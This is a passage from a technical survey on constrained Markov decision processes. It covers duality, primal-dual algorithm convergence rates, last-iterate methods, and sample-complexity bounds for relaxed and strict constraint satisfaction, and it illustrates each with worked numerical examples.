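$$\sum_a\mu(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a'),\qquad\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)=1 .$$

For unichain CMDPs, the solutions of the equations are exactly the occupancy measures of stationary policies, and duality again follows from linear programming. Many processes are only weakly communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, except for some states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. For these processes, the equations have solutions that no stationary policy attains.

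A machine with a fast mode and a slow mode illustrates this. A step in fast mode earns 1 and costs 1, a step in slow mode earns 0.4 and costs nothing, and switching takes a step that neither earns nor costs anything. The budget is 0.25 per step. The linear program's solution spends a quarter of the time in fast mode, the rest in slow mode, and no time switching, for a reward of 0.55 per step. A stationary policy that never switches stays in its starting mode, so it cannot split its time this way. One that switches with probability $3\delta$ per step from fast to slow and $\delta$ from slow to fast spends three times as long in slow mode as in fast mode, but it also spends time switching. Its reward approaches 0.55 as $\delta$ shrinks but never reaches it. The occupancy measures that stationary policies attain therefore do not form a convex set, and the earlier proof fails.

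Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, nevertheless proved strong duality over stationary policies for one constraint and finitely many states and actions, assuming only that the problem is feasible. The attainable measures include the relative interior of the polytope of solutions and all of its corners, so only some boundary points are missing. Attainable rewards therefore come arbitrarily close to the linear program's optimum. The dual function is also unchanged, since some corner is optimal for each fixed $\lambda$, so linear programming duality carries over. In the machine example $\lambda^*$ is 0.6 and the dual value is 0.55, which equals the supremum of the rewards even though no stationary policy earns it.

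As in the finite discounted case, Yu and colleagues use Slater's condition only to bound $\lambda^*$, which they need for the learning algorithm they build on the theorem. The argument fails for multichain CMDPs, where the process may be unable to move between separate groups of states, and they leave open whether duality holds over stationary policies in that case.

### When the starting distribution changes

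The dual of the linear program explains why the best policy depends on where the process starts. It has a number $W(s)$ for each state alongside the multiplier:

$$\min_{W,\;\lambda\ge 0}\ \sum_s\beta(s)W(s)+\lambda b\quad\text{subject to}\quad W(s)\ge r(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)W(s')$$

for every $s$ and $a$. At the optimum we can take $W(s)$ to be the best value attainable from $s$ when cost has the price $\lambda^*$. In an ordinary MDP there is no $\lambda$, and the same $W$ is optimal whatever the starting distribution $\beta$. With a budget, $\beta$ influences the price, the price influences the penalised reward, and the policy changes with it. In the left/right example of the previous section, the dual function is $\beta\max(0,1-\lambda)+(1-\beta)(1+\lambda)$, where $\beta$ is the probability of starting on the left. Its minimiser jumps from $\lambda^*=0$ to $\lambda^*=1$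 as $\beta$ passes 1/2, the point at which credit becomes scarce.

The dependence disappears if one imposes the budget separately for each starting state. The resulting policy, which remembers its starting state, is safe for every starting distribution but achieves a lower reward. In the left/right example with $\beta=0.75$, a single budget on the average over starting states allows a reward of 0.5, while separate budgets allow 0.25.

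Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study how far the optimal value can move when $\beta$ changes, without solving the CMDP again. Their best bound comes from the dual program above. The starting distribution appears only in its objective, so a solution $(W_0,\lambda_0)$ for one distribution still satisfies all the constraints for another, and

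$$V_r^*(\beta_1)\le\sum_s\beta_1(s)W_0(s)+\lambda_0 b .$$

In the left/right example, the dual solution for $\beta=0.75$ gives the bound $2(1-\beta_1)$, which is exact for every $\beta_1\ge 1/2$. At $\beta_1=0.4$ the bound is 1.2 but the true value is 1, because the optimal Lagrange multiplier is different there.

Tercan and Ozay also derive one bound from perturbation theory for linear programs and another from the concavity of the optimal value in $\beta$. They compared all three bounds on 100 random CMDPs with 100 states, three actions and two constraints, starting from a uniform distribution. The figures are each bound's median excess over the true optimum, in percent, for different total variation distances between the new distribution and the uniform one (0 for identical distributions, 1 for disjoint ones).

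| Distance from uniform | Dual solution | Perturbation | Concavity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25–0.5 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.5–0.75 | 0.05 | 3.7 | 18.7 |
| 0.75–1 | 0.30 | 9.1 | 61.2 |

These figures concern the best reward attainable after the change, and the old policy often no longer performs well. In a simulated pendulum that hangs partly in water, with budgets for time under water and for torque, Tercan and Ozay drew 100 random starting distributions and counted how often a policy stayed within the budgets and within 0.01 of the optimum. The policy optimal for a start near upright met both criteria for 33% of the distributions, the policy for a start at the bottom for 1%, and the policy for a uniform start for 51%. Most of the upright policy's failures came from exceeding the torque budget. It needs little torque near the top, so a budget on expected cost allowed it to use a lot in states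 it seldom reached. The other two policies stayed within the budgets more often, but were too cautious and lost a little reward.

Re-solving the CMDP for each of the 100 distributions took about 16 minutes, and the dual bound gave nearly the same answers (26%, 1% and 51%) in 0.03 seconds. Checking the budgets requires no bound, because the cost of a fixed policy is linear in $\beta$.

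## Primal-dual algorithms and their convergence

By strong duality, $(\pi^*,\lambda^*)$ is a saddle point of the Lagrangian, meaning that $\pi^*$ maximises $L(\cdot,\lambda^*)$ and $\lambda^*$ minimises $L(\pi^*,\cdot)$. Primal-dual algorithms search for this point by updating the policy and the multiplier in turn. Here we assume that the model is known, or that the reward and cost of any policy can be computed exactly, so we only consider how many iterations the algorithms need.

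### The basic loop

Choose a step size $\eta$ and an upper limit $U$ for the multiplier, and start from $\lambda_1=0$. Iteration $t$ has two steps:

1. Find a policy $\pi_t$ that maximises $L(\cdot,\lambda_t)$. This is an ordinary MDP with reward $r-\lambda_t c$.
2. Set $\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(V_c^{\pi_t}-b)$, and move the result to the nearest point of $[0,U]$ if it falls outside.

The multiplier $\lambda_t$ increases when $V_c^{\pi_t}$ exceeds the limit $b$ and decreases when $V_c^{\pi_t}$ is below it. This update is subgradient descent on the dual function $d$, because $b-V_c^{\pi_t}$ is a subgradient of $d$ at $\lambda_t$. After $T$ iterations the algorithm returns the uniform mixture $\bar\pi$ of $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$.

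The proof that $\bar\pi$ is nearly optimal treats the multiplier as an online learner and bounds its regret. Write $g_t=b-V_c^{\pi_t}$, which lies between $-H$ and $H$. Moving a number to the nearest point of $[0,U]$ cannot take it further from any $\lambda$ in that interval, so

$$(\lambda_{t+1}-\lambda)^2\le(\lambda_t-\lambda)^2-2\eta\,g_t(\lambda_t-\lambda)+\eta^2g_t^2 .$$

Summing over $t$ cancels the intermediate squares and leaves

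$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t(\lambda_t-\lambda)\le\frac{\lambda^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta H^2T}{2}.$$

The policy enters through the first step of the loop. Since $\pi_t$ maximises the Lagrangian at $\lambda_t$, we have $V_r^{\pi_t}+\lambda_tg_t=d(\lambda_t)\ge V_r^*$, and so $V_r^*-V_r^{\pi_t}\le\lambda_tg_t$. Adding this up, inserting the regret bound and dividing by $T$ gives, for every $\lambda$ in $[0,U]$,

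$$V_r^*-V_r^{\bar\pi}+\lambda\,(V_c^{\bar\pi}-b)\le\frac{\lambda^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta H^2}{2}.$$

With $\lambda=0$ this bounds the reward gap by $\eta H^2/2$. With $\lambda=U$ it almost bounds the violation, except that the reward gap on the left may be negative, since a mixture that overspends can earn more than $V_r^*$. Strong duality limits how much more, because $V_r^{\bar\pi}\le V_r^*+\lambda^*(V_c^{\bar\pi}-b)$. Substituting this yields

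$$(U-\lambda^*)(V_c^{\bar\pi}-b)\le\frac{U^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta H^2}{2}.$$

This is why $U$ has to be larger than $\lambda^*$, since at $U=\lambda^*$ the left side vanishes and the inequality is empty. The bound $\lambda^*\le H/\zeta$ from the previous section suggests $U=2H/\zeta$. With $\eta=U/(H\sqrt T)$ we get

$$V_r^*-V_r^{\bar\pi}\le\frac{H^2}{\zeta\sqrt T},\qquad V_c^{\bar\pi}-b\le\frac{2H}{\sqrt T},$$

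so an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations. The step size determines which of the two bounds pays for a small Slater margin. With $\eta=1/\sqrt T$ the reward gap is at most $H^2/(2\sqrt T)$, whatever $\zeta$ is, and the factor $1/\zeta$ moves to the violation.

In the fast/slow example $H=1$ and $\zeta=0.25$, so $U=8$, and for $T=400$ the step size is 0.4. The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 0, where fast is the better action. Playing fast overspends by 0.75 and raises $\lambda$ by 0.3, so after two fast policies $\lambda$ is 0.6, where the two actions tie. If we break ties in favour of slow, $\lambda$ drops by 0.1 to 0.5, the next policy plays fast and raises it to 0.8, and three slow policies bring it back to 0.5. The algorithm then repeats this cycle of one "always fast" policy and three "always slow" policies. Over 400 iterations it plays fast 102 times,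 so the mixture plays fast with probability 0.255, earns 0.553 and overspends by 0.005, which is within the theorem's bound of 0.1.

None of the 400 policies is good on its own. A smaller step size narrows the band in which $\lambda$ moves, but the best response still jumps from one extreme to the other whenever $\lambda$ crosses 0.6. If the state space is small enough, we can average the policies' occupancy measures and extract one stationary policy with the same reward and cost as the mixture. This is not possible with neural networks.

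### One policy step per multiplier step

Solving an MDP to completion wastes computation when $\lambda$ has barely changed since the last solve. The natural policy gradient primal-dual method (NPG-PD), which Dongsheng Ding and co-authors introduced in 2020, takes a single policy improvement step instead. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the full analysis.

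Let $A_t(s,a)$ be the advantage of action $a$ in state $s$, meaning the penalised value gained by taking $a$ once and following $\pi_t$ afterwards, compared with following $\pi_t$ throughout. The policy update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_t(a\mid s)}{Z_t(s)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta_1}{1-\gamma}A_t(s,a)\Big),$$

where $Z_t(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier moves as before, with its own step size $\eta_2$. A plain gradient step would change the policy little in states that $\pi_t$ seldom visits. The natural gradient rescales the step by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities, and the visit frequencies cancel.

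With $\eta_1=2\log A$ and $\eta_2=2(1-\gamma)/\sqrt T$, Ding and colleagues prove that over $T$ iterations the average reward gap is at most $7/((1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T)$ and the average constraint violation is at most $(2/\zeta+4\zeta)/((1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T)$. Both bounds apply to the mixture and have the same order in $T$ as those of the basic loop, but each iteration requires far less computation.

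Neither bound contains the number of states or actions. The proof starts from the performance difference lemma, which expresses the shortfall of $\pi_t$ against $\pi^*$ as an average of $A_t$ over the states and actions that $\pi^*$ visits. The update rule makes $A_t$ proportional to $\log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)+\log Z_t$. The average of the first term under $\pi^*$ is the step's reduction in the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) from $\pi^*$ to the current policy. These reductions add up to at most $\log A$ if the first policy is uniform, and the choice of $\eta_1$ cancels $\log A$. The improvement in penalised value at each step bounds the $\log Z_t$ terms, and the total improvement is bounded apart from the drift of $\lambda$. The states appear only as weights that sum to one, so their number doesn't affect the bounds.

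*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists the method's guarantee as dimension-dependent, which does not match the theorem. The computation per iteration does grow with the size of the problem, since each iteration computes $SA$ advantages.

For plain policy gradients, by contrast, the best bound Ding and colleagues prove shrinks only as $T^{-1/4}$ and grows with both $SA$ and the mismatch between the starting distribution and the states that $\pi^*$ visits. It also requires an initial policy that already earns at least $V_r^*$, such as the best policy without the constraint.

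### Why the policies cycle

NPG-PD moves the policy smoothly, but the last policy still need not be good. In the fast/slow example, with $p$ the probability of playing fast, the two updates are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}\ \text{ rises by }\ \eta_1(0.6-\lambda),\qquad \lambda\ \text{ rises by }\ \eta_2(p-0.25).$$

The pair $(p, \lambda)$ stays fixed if it starts at $(0.25, 0.6)$ and circles that point if it starts anywhere else. While $\lambda$ is below 0.6, $p$ rises, and once $p$ passes 0.25, $\lambda$ rises too. By the time $p$ has fallen back to 0.25, $\lambda$ is well above 0.6, so $p$ keeps falling. With infinitely small steps the path is a closed loop, and finite steps push it slightly outwards. The time average along the loop is $(0.25, 0.6)$, even though the pair never gets any closer to that point.

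Oscillation also appears in experiments. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran NPG-PD on a two-action problem of this kind, and its iterates kept oscillating. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report a test in which the oscillation left the final policy violating its constraint. A controller-style multiplier update removed the oscillation in the same test but earned much less reward.

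In practice, people deploy the final policy anyway, because a mixture of thousands of networks is impractical to store and a policy drawn from it may violate the constraints by a wide margin. Recent work has therefore focused mainly on the last iterate.

### Entropy regularisation

The basic loop jumps because the best response to a price is deterministic. Adding $\tau$ times the policy's entropy to the reward, where entropy measures how random its choices are, makes the best response random, unique and smooth in $\lambda$. In the example it becomes

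$$p(\lambda)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(\lambda-0.6)/\tau}} .$$

With the entropy term, the only best response at $\lambda=0.6+\tau\ln3$ (0.71 for $\tau=0.1$) is the right policy, which plays fast exactly a quarter of the time. In general, the entropy term also biases the solution by an amount of order $\tau$.

Reducing $\tau$ shrinks the bias but makes the policy more sensitive to the multiplier $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.01 too low, the example's policy takes the fast action with probability 0.27 for $\tau=0.1$ and 0.48 for $\tau=0.01$. The convergence rates below all reflect this trade-off.

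Lu and colleagues run gradient descent on the regularised dual function, whose gradient has a Lipschitz constant of at most order $1/\tau$. For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, natural policy gradient on the regularised MDP converges exponentially fast, so each inner solve takes about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps. With $\tau$ of order $\varepsilon$, a policy error of $\varepsilon$ requires the dual function to be within order $\varepsilon^3$ of its minimum, which takes gradient descent about $1/\varepsilon^4$ iterations. Adding a small quadratic term $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lambda^2$ makes the dual strongly convex. With $\mu$ also of order $\varepsilon$, gradient descent then needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations, the same order as for the mixture.

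The inner loop can shrink to a single step. If $\lambda$ moves slowly, so does the regularised optimum, and one policy step from the previous iterate is enough to stay close to it. Lu and colleagues first get $1/\varepsilon^5$ for this version, then improve it to $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ by solving the first regularised problem accurately. This starts the policy near its target, where each policy step roughly squares the remaining error. With $K$ policy steps per multiplier step the exponent is $2+3/2^K$, so two steps give 2.75 and three give about 2.4.

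After the loop, however, their algorithm fixes the final multiplier and solves the regularised problem once more, instead of returning the loop's last policy. This gives a single policy that an operator can deploy, but the theorem guarantees less about the policies produced during the loop than the term "last iterate" suggests.

### Methods whose own iterates converge

Ding and colleagues' 2023 paper gives two algorithms in which the iterates themselves approach the solution. One adds $\tau$ times the entropy and $\tfrac{\tau}{2}\lambda^2$ to the Lagrangian and updates the policy and the multiplier simultaneously with the same step size $\eta$. After $t$ iterations the squared distance to the regularised saddle point is at most

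$$e^{-\eta\tau t}\,\Phi_1+C^2\,\frac{\eta}{\tau},$$

where $\Phi_1$ is the initial squared distance and $C$ depends on the problem. Ding and colleagues take $\tau$ of order $\varepsilon^2$ and $\eta$ of order $\varepsilon^4$. The second term is then of order $\varepsilon^2$, which means a distance of order $\varepsilon$, and the first term needs about $1/(\eta\tau)=1/\varepsilon^6$ iterations to die out. The method also keeps every action's probability above a small floor so that the entropy gradient stays bounded. Its rate depends on the number of actions only through $\log A$ and not at all on the number of states.

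The other algorithm uses optimistic gradients and no regularisation. At each iteration it takes a provisional step using the previous gradient, evaluates the gradient at the provisional point, and then steps from the original position using that new gradient. This damps the circling. The distance to the set of solutions shrinks by a constant factor per iteration, so the number of iterations grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

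The assumptions are strong, though. All optimal policies must have the same state visitation distribution, and the starting distribution must give every state positive probability (coverage). The exponent of the rate also shrinks with $1/(SA)$ and with the cube of the smallest starting probability, and it includes a constant that the theorem does not bound from below. For a large problem, the guaranteed progress per iteration could be negligible.

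Coverage is harder to satisfy in a constrained MDP than in an ordinary one, where one can train from a uniform starting distribution and deploy from another. With a constraint, the problem itself depends on the starting distribution, as the previous section showed. For example, a robot that always starts from its charging station fails the coverage condition.

The augmented Lagrangian method, a standard tool of constrained optimisation, replaces the linear price on overspending with a quadratic penalty. For one constraint it maximises

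$$V_r^\pi-\frac{\beta}{2}\max\Big\{0,\;V_c^\pi-b+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\Big\}^2$$

over policies and then updates $\lambda$ with a step size proportional to $\beta$. In the fast/slow example the maximiser is $p=0.25+(0.6-\lambda)/\beta$ as long as this lies between 0 and 1. That is a single randomised policy, and at $\lambda=0.6$ it is exactly the right one, without any entropy bias. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, use the step size $\beta/2$, which halves the overspend at each iteration. With $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=0$ at the start, $p$ runs through 0.85, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.325 on its way to 0.25.

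The inner problem is hard because the square of an expected cost is not a sum of per-step costs, so the penalised problem is no longer an ordinary MDP. The penalised problem is still concave in the occupancy measure, which gives $1/\varepsilon^2$ outer iterations, but solving each inner problem by policy gradients brings the total to $1/\varepsilon^6$. The method extends to neural networks, and on the Safety-Gymnasium control tasks it performed about as well as heavily engineered baselines.

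### Current rates

The table counts policy-gradient evaluations up to logarithmic factors. All the methods assume a positive Slater margin, and all but the first return a single policy. The rates and assumptions for the last-iterate methods come from an October 2026 comparison by Lu and colleagues, which includes a 2026 result by Mondal and Aggarwal for general policy classes.

| Method | Policy class | Evaluations | Further assumptions and caveats |
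|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD | Tabular | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | Guarantee for the mixture only |
| Regularised primal-dual | Tabular | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | One constraint; floor on action probabilities; need for coverage disputed |
| Optimistic primal-dual | Tabular | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | One constraint; coverage; unique optimal state frequencies; uncontrolled constant |
| Augmented Lagrangian | Tabular | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | Coverage; inner loop |
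| Dual descent, two regularisers | Tabular | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | Inner loop |
| Same, one policy step | Tabular | $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ | Accurate first solve |
| Same, one policy step | Log-linear | $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ | Approximation error at most order $\varepsilon^4$ |
| Mondal and Aggarwal | General | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | One constraint; compatible approximation; non-degenerate Fisher matrix; approximation error at most order $\varepsilon^6$ |

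Ding and colleagues say that their regularised method, in the second row, does not need an exploratory starting distribution, but Lu and colleagues mark it as requiring coverage. The comparison also lists a rate of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, without the uncontrolled constant, for a 2022 dual method by Ying and colleagues that assumes coverage and a single constraint and uses an inner loop. Without coverage, the best rate listed for a single returned policy is $1/\varepsilon^2$.

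The last two rows concern policies with fewer parameters than state-action pairs. A log-linear policy gives action $a$ a probability proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)}$ for known features $\phi$. The approximation error is the part of the action values that the features cannot represent. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, an error of order $\varepsilon^4$ is about $10^{-4}$, which few practical feature sets will reach. General classes such as neural networks require more assumptions. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) sorts the existing results by their conditions. A 2024 result by Montenegro and colleagues assumes gradient domination, meaning that any policy with a small gradient is close to optimal. Mondal and Aggarwal instead assume that the action values are nearly linear in the policy's score vectors (the gradients of its log-probabilities)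 and that the Fisher matrix stays well away from singular. The Fisher condition fails even for log-linear policies.

### Switching without a multiplier

Constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO; Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) uses no Lagrange multipliers. At every iteration, it estimates the current policy's costs. If none exceeds its budget by more than a small tolerance, the algorithm adds the current policy to a list and takes one policy step to increase reward. Otherwise, it takes one step to reduce a cost that does. It returns a policy drawn uniformly from the list. In the example, $p$ climbs until it is slightly above 0.25 and then stays close to that value.

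With natural policy gradient steps, the reward gap and the constraint violation both shrink as $1/\sqrt T$. The random draw is less worrying than in a primal-dual mixture because every policy on the list passed the cost check, so the drawn policy exceeds its budget by at most the tolerance plus the estimation error. The algorithm also doesn't need an upper limit $U$, so it doesn't need an estimate of $\zeta$ to set one.

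Xu and colleagues' main argument for switching is that a multiplier adjusts slowly. If the basic loop in the example started at $\lambda=8$ instead of 0, it would play slow about 75 times in a row before trying fast, even though the policy was safe from the start. They also point to a theoretical advantage with function approximation, where the bound on NPG-PD's violation at the time shrank only as $T^{-1/4}$. Ding and colleagues later improved that bound to $T^{-1/2}$, which removed the advantage.

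### A tighter budget for zero violation

The guarantees so far allow the output to exceed the budget by $\varepsilon$. To avoid this, we can run the same algorithm with the smaller budget $b-\Delta$. If the output exceeds the smaller budget by at most $\Delta$, it meets the original one. By the mixing argument of the first section, tightening the budget lowers the optimal reward by at most $H\Delta/\zeta$.

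For the basic loop, let $\Delta=2H/\sqrt T$, with $T$ large enough that $\Delta\le\zeta/2$. The tightened problem still has a margin of at least $\zeta/2$, so $U=4H/\zeta$ is a safe limit. The mixture's cost exceeds $b-\Delta$ by at most $2H/\sqrt T=\Delta$, so it is at most $b$. The optimisation and the tightening each add at most $2H^2/(\zeta\sqrt T)$ to the reward gap. Reaching a gap of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes $16H^4/(\zeta^2\varepsilon^2)$ iterations, which is still of order $1/\varepsilon^2$.

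The worst-case $\Delta$ can be much larger than necessary. In the example with $T=400$, it is 0.1, which lowers the budget to 0.15 and the reward from 0.55 to about 0.49. Without any tightening, the loop exceeded the original budget by only 0.005.

Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, applied this idea with a generative model instead of a known one. They tighten the constraint in the linear program and run a randomised primal-dual method on the occupancy measure and the multipliers. Averaging the occupancy measures gives one stationary policy instead of a mixture. They report zero violation with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, whereas the best earlier method needed about $1/\varepsilon^5$. Their analysis applies the tightening to the dual problem first, because tightening the primal problem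 directly gave a worse dependence on $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The meaning of "zero violation" depends on the algorithm. For NPG-PD, Ding and colleagues prove it for the average over iterations, so individual policies may still violate the constraint. For their two last-iterate methods, tightening the constraint ensures that the final policy satisfies the original one after enough iterations.

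## Sample complexity when small violations are allowed and when none are

The previous section took the transition probabilities as known. When they are unknown, an algorithm has to estimate them from samples, and estimation errors can lower the returned policy's reward, make it violate the constraint, or both. The number of samples needed depends on how much violation is allowed. Sample counts in this section leave out constants and logarithms, and $H$ stands for $1/(1-\gamma)$ in discounted problems. Under relaxed feasibility, which allows a violation of up to $\varepsilon$, a CMDP takes no more samples than an ordinary MDP. Strict feasibility, which allows none, can take $H^2/\zeta^2$ times as many. Vaswani and colleagues proved both results for discounted CMDPs with a generative model, and also proved that no algorithm can avoid this extra factor in the worst case.

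### Planning in an estimated model

Their algorithm takes rewards and costs as known, since estimating them is easier than estimating transitions. It has five steps:

1. Draw $N$ next states for each of the $SA$ state-action pairs and use the observed frequencies as the estimated model.
2. Add to each reward a small random number, drawn uniformly from $[0,\omega]$.
3. Replace the budget $b$ by $b'$, which is slightly above $b$ for relaxed feasibility and slightly below $b$ for strict feasibility.
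4. Run the basic primal-dual loop of the previous section on the estimated CMDP, but round the multiplier after each update to the nearest point of a fine grid on $[0,U]$.
5. Return the uniform mixture of the policies that the loop produced.

All the sampling happens in the first step, so the loop costs only computation.

The algorithm needs the random numbers and the grid because it picks policies that look good in the same samples used to evaluate them. If we fix a policy before drawing any samples, its value in the estimated model is within about $\sqrt{H^3/N}$ of its true value. (The error in each estimated transition can shift the estimated value of the next state by about $H/\sqrt N$, and $H$ such errors could add up to $H^2/\sqrt N$. They add up to less because the total reward of a run is at most $H$, which limits how much the values can fluctuate along the way.) This bound doesn't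 apply to the policies in the loop, because they depend on the samples.

A simple remedy is to require accuracy for all $A^S$ deterministic policies at once, but this multiplies the samples by about $S$. The best earlier model-based bound, from HasanzadeZonuzy, Kalathil and Shakkottai in 2021, had this extra factor, at $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$. The grid allows an argument that needs fewer samples, because the loop can now produce only one policy per grid point, namely the best policy for the reward $r-\lambda c$ in the estimated model. For each of these policies, the proof uses a technique from work on ordinary MDPs. It alters the estimated model at a single pair $(s,a)$ so that the process stays in $s$ forever and collects a reward $u$ at each step. The best policy of the altered model does not depend on the samples drawn at $(s,a)$, so the standard error bound applies to that policy at $(s,a)$.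 For one value of $u$, the altered model has the same best policy as the original.

That value of $u$ depends on the samples, but any nearby value gives the same policy if the best action in every state is better than the second best by a clear gap. The random numbers added to the rewards create such a gap with high probability, so a finite list of candidates for $u$ is enough. $N$ depends on the sizes of this list and of the grid only through their logarithms. For $H=100$ and $\varepsilon=5$, the grid has roughly ten million points, and the natural logarithm of its size is about 16.

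The argument covers only the policies that the loop can produce and mixtures of them. If the model were known, we could average the occupancy measures and extract a single stationary policy. Here the extracted policy would match the mixture only in the estimated model, so the theorem does not bound its true cost. For the same reason, Vaswani and colleagues cannot replace the loop with an arbitrary CMDP solver, such as a linear program. Their bound for that case is again $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$.

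### What each standard costs

The total number of samples that the algorithm needs is about

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for relaxed feasibility},\qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{ for strict feasibility.}$$

For relaxed feasibility the algorithm uses the budget $b'=b+\tfrac38\varepsilon$. If the estimated costs are off by at most $\tfrac38\varepsilon$, the true best policy $\pi^*$ still fits this looser budget in the estimated model, so the constraint causes no loss of reward. The returned policy can exceed $b$ by $\tfrac38\varepsilon$ from the looser budget, $\tfrac14\varepsilon$ from stopping the loop early and $\tfrac38\varepsilon$ from estimation, for a total of $\varepsilon$. Accuracy of order $\varepsilon$ takes $N\approx H^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples per state-action pair. No algorithm can use fewer, because an ordinary MDP is a CMDP whose budget never binds,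 and ordinary MDPs need $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples in total.

The looser budget also keeps the margin $\zeta$ from entering this bound through the multiplier. The loop requires $U>\lambda^*$, and without the looser budget $\lambda^*$ can be as large as $H/\zeta$. With it, the safest policy in the estimated CMDP stays below $b+\tfrac38\varepsilon$ by an amount of order $\varepsilon$, even if $\zeta=0$, so the optimal multiplier is at most of order $H/\varepsilon$. A large $U$ means more iterations, of order $H^4/\varepsilon^4$, and a longer grid, but hardly any more samples.

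For strict feasibility the algorithm uses $b'=b-\Delta$, and $\Delta$ has to cover the error in the estimated cost. As before, this tightening loses about $\lambda^*\Delta$ in reward, which can be as large as $H\Delta/\zeta$. (The proof pays for $2\Delta$, because $\pi^*$ may appear to cost $b+\Delta$ while the algorithm plans for $b-\Delta$.) Keeping the loss below $\varepsilon$ requires $\Delta$ to be about $\varepsilon\zeta/H$. The algorithm must therefore estimate costs to this accuracy, which takes

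$$N\approx\frac{H^3}{\Delta^2}=\frac{H^3}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{H^2}{\zeta^2}$$

samples per pair.

Suppose $H=100$ and $\zeta=10$, and we can accept a loss of $\varepsilon=5$ out of a maximum reward of 100. Relaxed feasibility takes on the order of $100^3/25=40{,}000$ samples per state-action pair. Strict feasibility needs $\Delta\approx 0.5$ and takes 100 times as many, or 4 million. If the margin $\zeta$ were 1, it would take 10,000 times as many. These figures leave out the constants in the proofs, which are large, and about 2,500 times larger for the strict bound than for the relaxed one. The theorems therefore show how the sample size scales but are not a guide to choosing $N$.

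Long horizons are less of a problem than the power $H^5$ suggests. If we measure everything per step, with $\bar\varepsilon=\varepsilon/H$ and $\bar\zeta=\zeta/H$, the bounds become $SAH/\bar\varepsilon^2$ when small violations are allowed and $SAH/(\bar\varepsilon^2\bar\zeta^2)$ when none are. Both grow linearly with the horizon. Requiring strict feasibility multiplies the bound by $1/\bar\zeta^2$, which is 100 for a per-step margin of 0.1 at any horizon.

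The derivation also shows that the sample complexity depends on the multiplier $\lambda^*$, for which $H/\zeta$ is only an upper bound. If one more unit of budget would add little reward, a much larger $\Delta$ would suffice. The algorithm cannot use this larger value, because it sets $\Delta$ from $\zeta$.

### Why strict feasibility needs more samples

Vaswani and colleagues explain their lower bound with a choice between two options. Again let $H=100$ and $\zeta=10$, and let the budget be 50. The risky option has reward 100 and cost 60, and the safe option has reward 0 and cost 40. The best policy picks each with probability 1/2, which gives an average reward of 50 and uses the whole budget on average.

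Suppose an algorithm knows everything exactly except the cost of the safe option, which it estimates as 40.4. The best policy now appears to cost 50.2, which is over the budget. To satisfy the constraint, the algorithm must choose the safe option with probability $10/19.6\approx0.51$, which loses about 1 unit of reward. In general, an error of $\varepsilon'$ in the cost loses about $H\varepsilon'/(4\zeta)$ in reward, which is 2.5 times the error here. In an ordinary MDP, misjudging the value of one option by 0.4 can never lose more than 0.4. If the algorithm instead estimates the safe option's cost as 39.6, it chooses that option with probability 0.49 and exceeds the budget by 0.2.

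The formal proof extends this difficulty to $SA$ actions. A tree of deterministic moves leads from the start to $S+1$ gates. At each gate the agent can take a safe branch, which earns nothing and stays $\zeta$ under the budget, or enter a loop, which earns 1 per step until the process drops out. Entering the loop exceeds the budget by an amount of order $\zeta$, but the excess is smaller the longer the process stays in. The agent chooses among $A$ actions in the loop, each with its own probability of staying, about $1-1/H$. At the extra gate, one known action has a slightly higher probability of staying than the rest. In each of the $SA$ alternative problems, one unknown action has an even higher probability.

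The hidden action raises the probability of staying by about $\varepsilon'/H^2$, where $\varepsilon'=\varepsilon\zeta/H$. This raises the reward of the loop by only $\varepsilon'$, and an algorithm for ordinary MDPs could ignore it. But it also reduces the overspend by about $\varepsilon'$, which lets the agent enter the loop more often, and that is worth about $H\varepsilon'/\zeta=\varepsilon$. A strictly feasible and $\varepsilon$-optimal algorithm therefore has to find the hidden action. Detecting a change of $\varepsilon'/H^2$ in a probability whose samples have variance of about $1/H$ takes

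$$\frac{1/H}{(\varepsilon'/H^2)^2}=\frac{H^3}{\varepsilon'^2}=\frac{H^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

samples, and there are $SA$ candidates to test. The lower bound is thus $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, which matches the algorithm's. It holds for $\gamma$ close to 1 and small $\varepsilon$.

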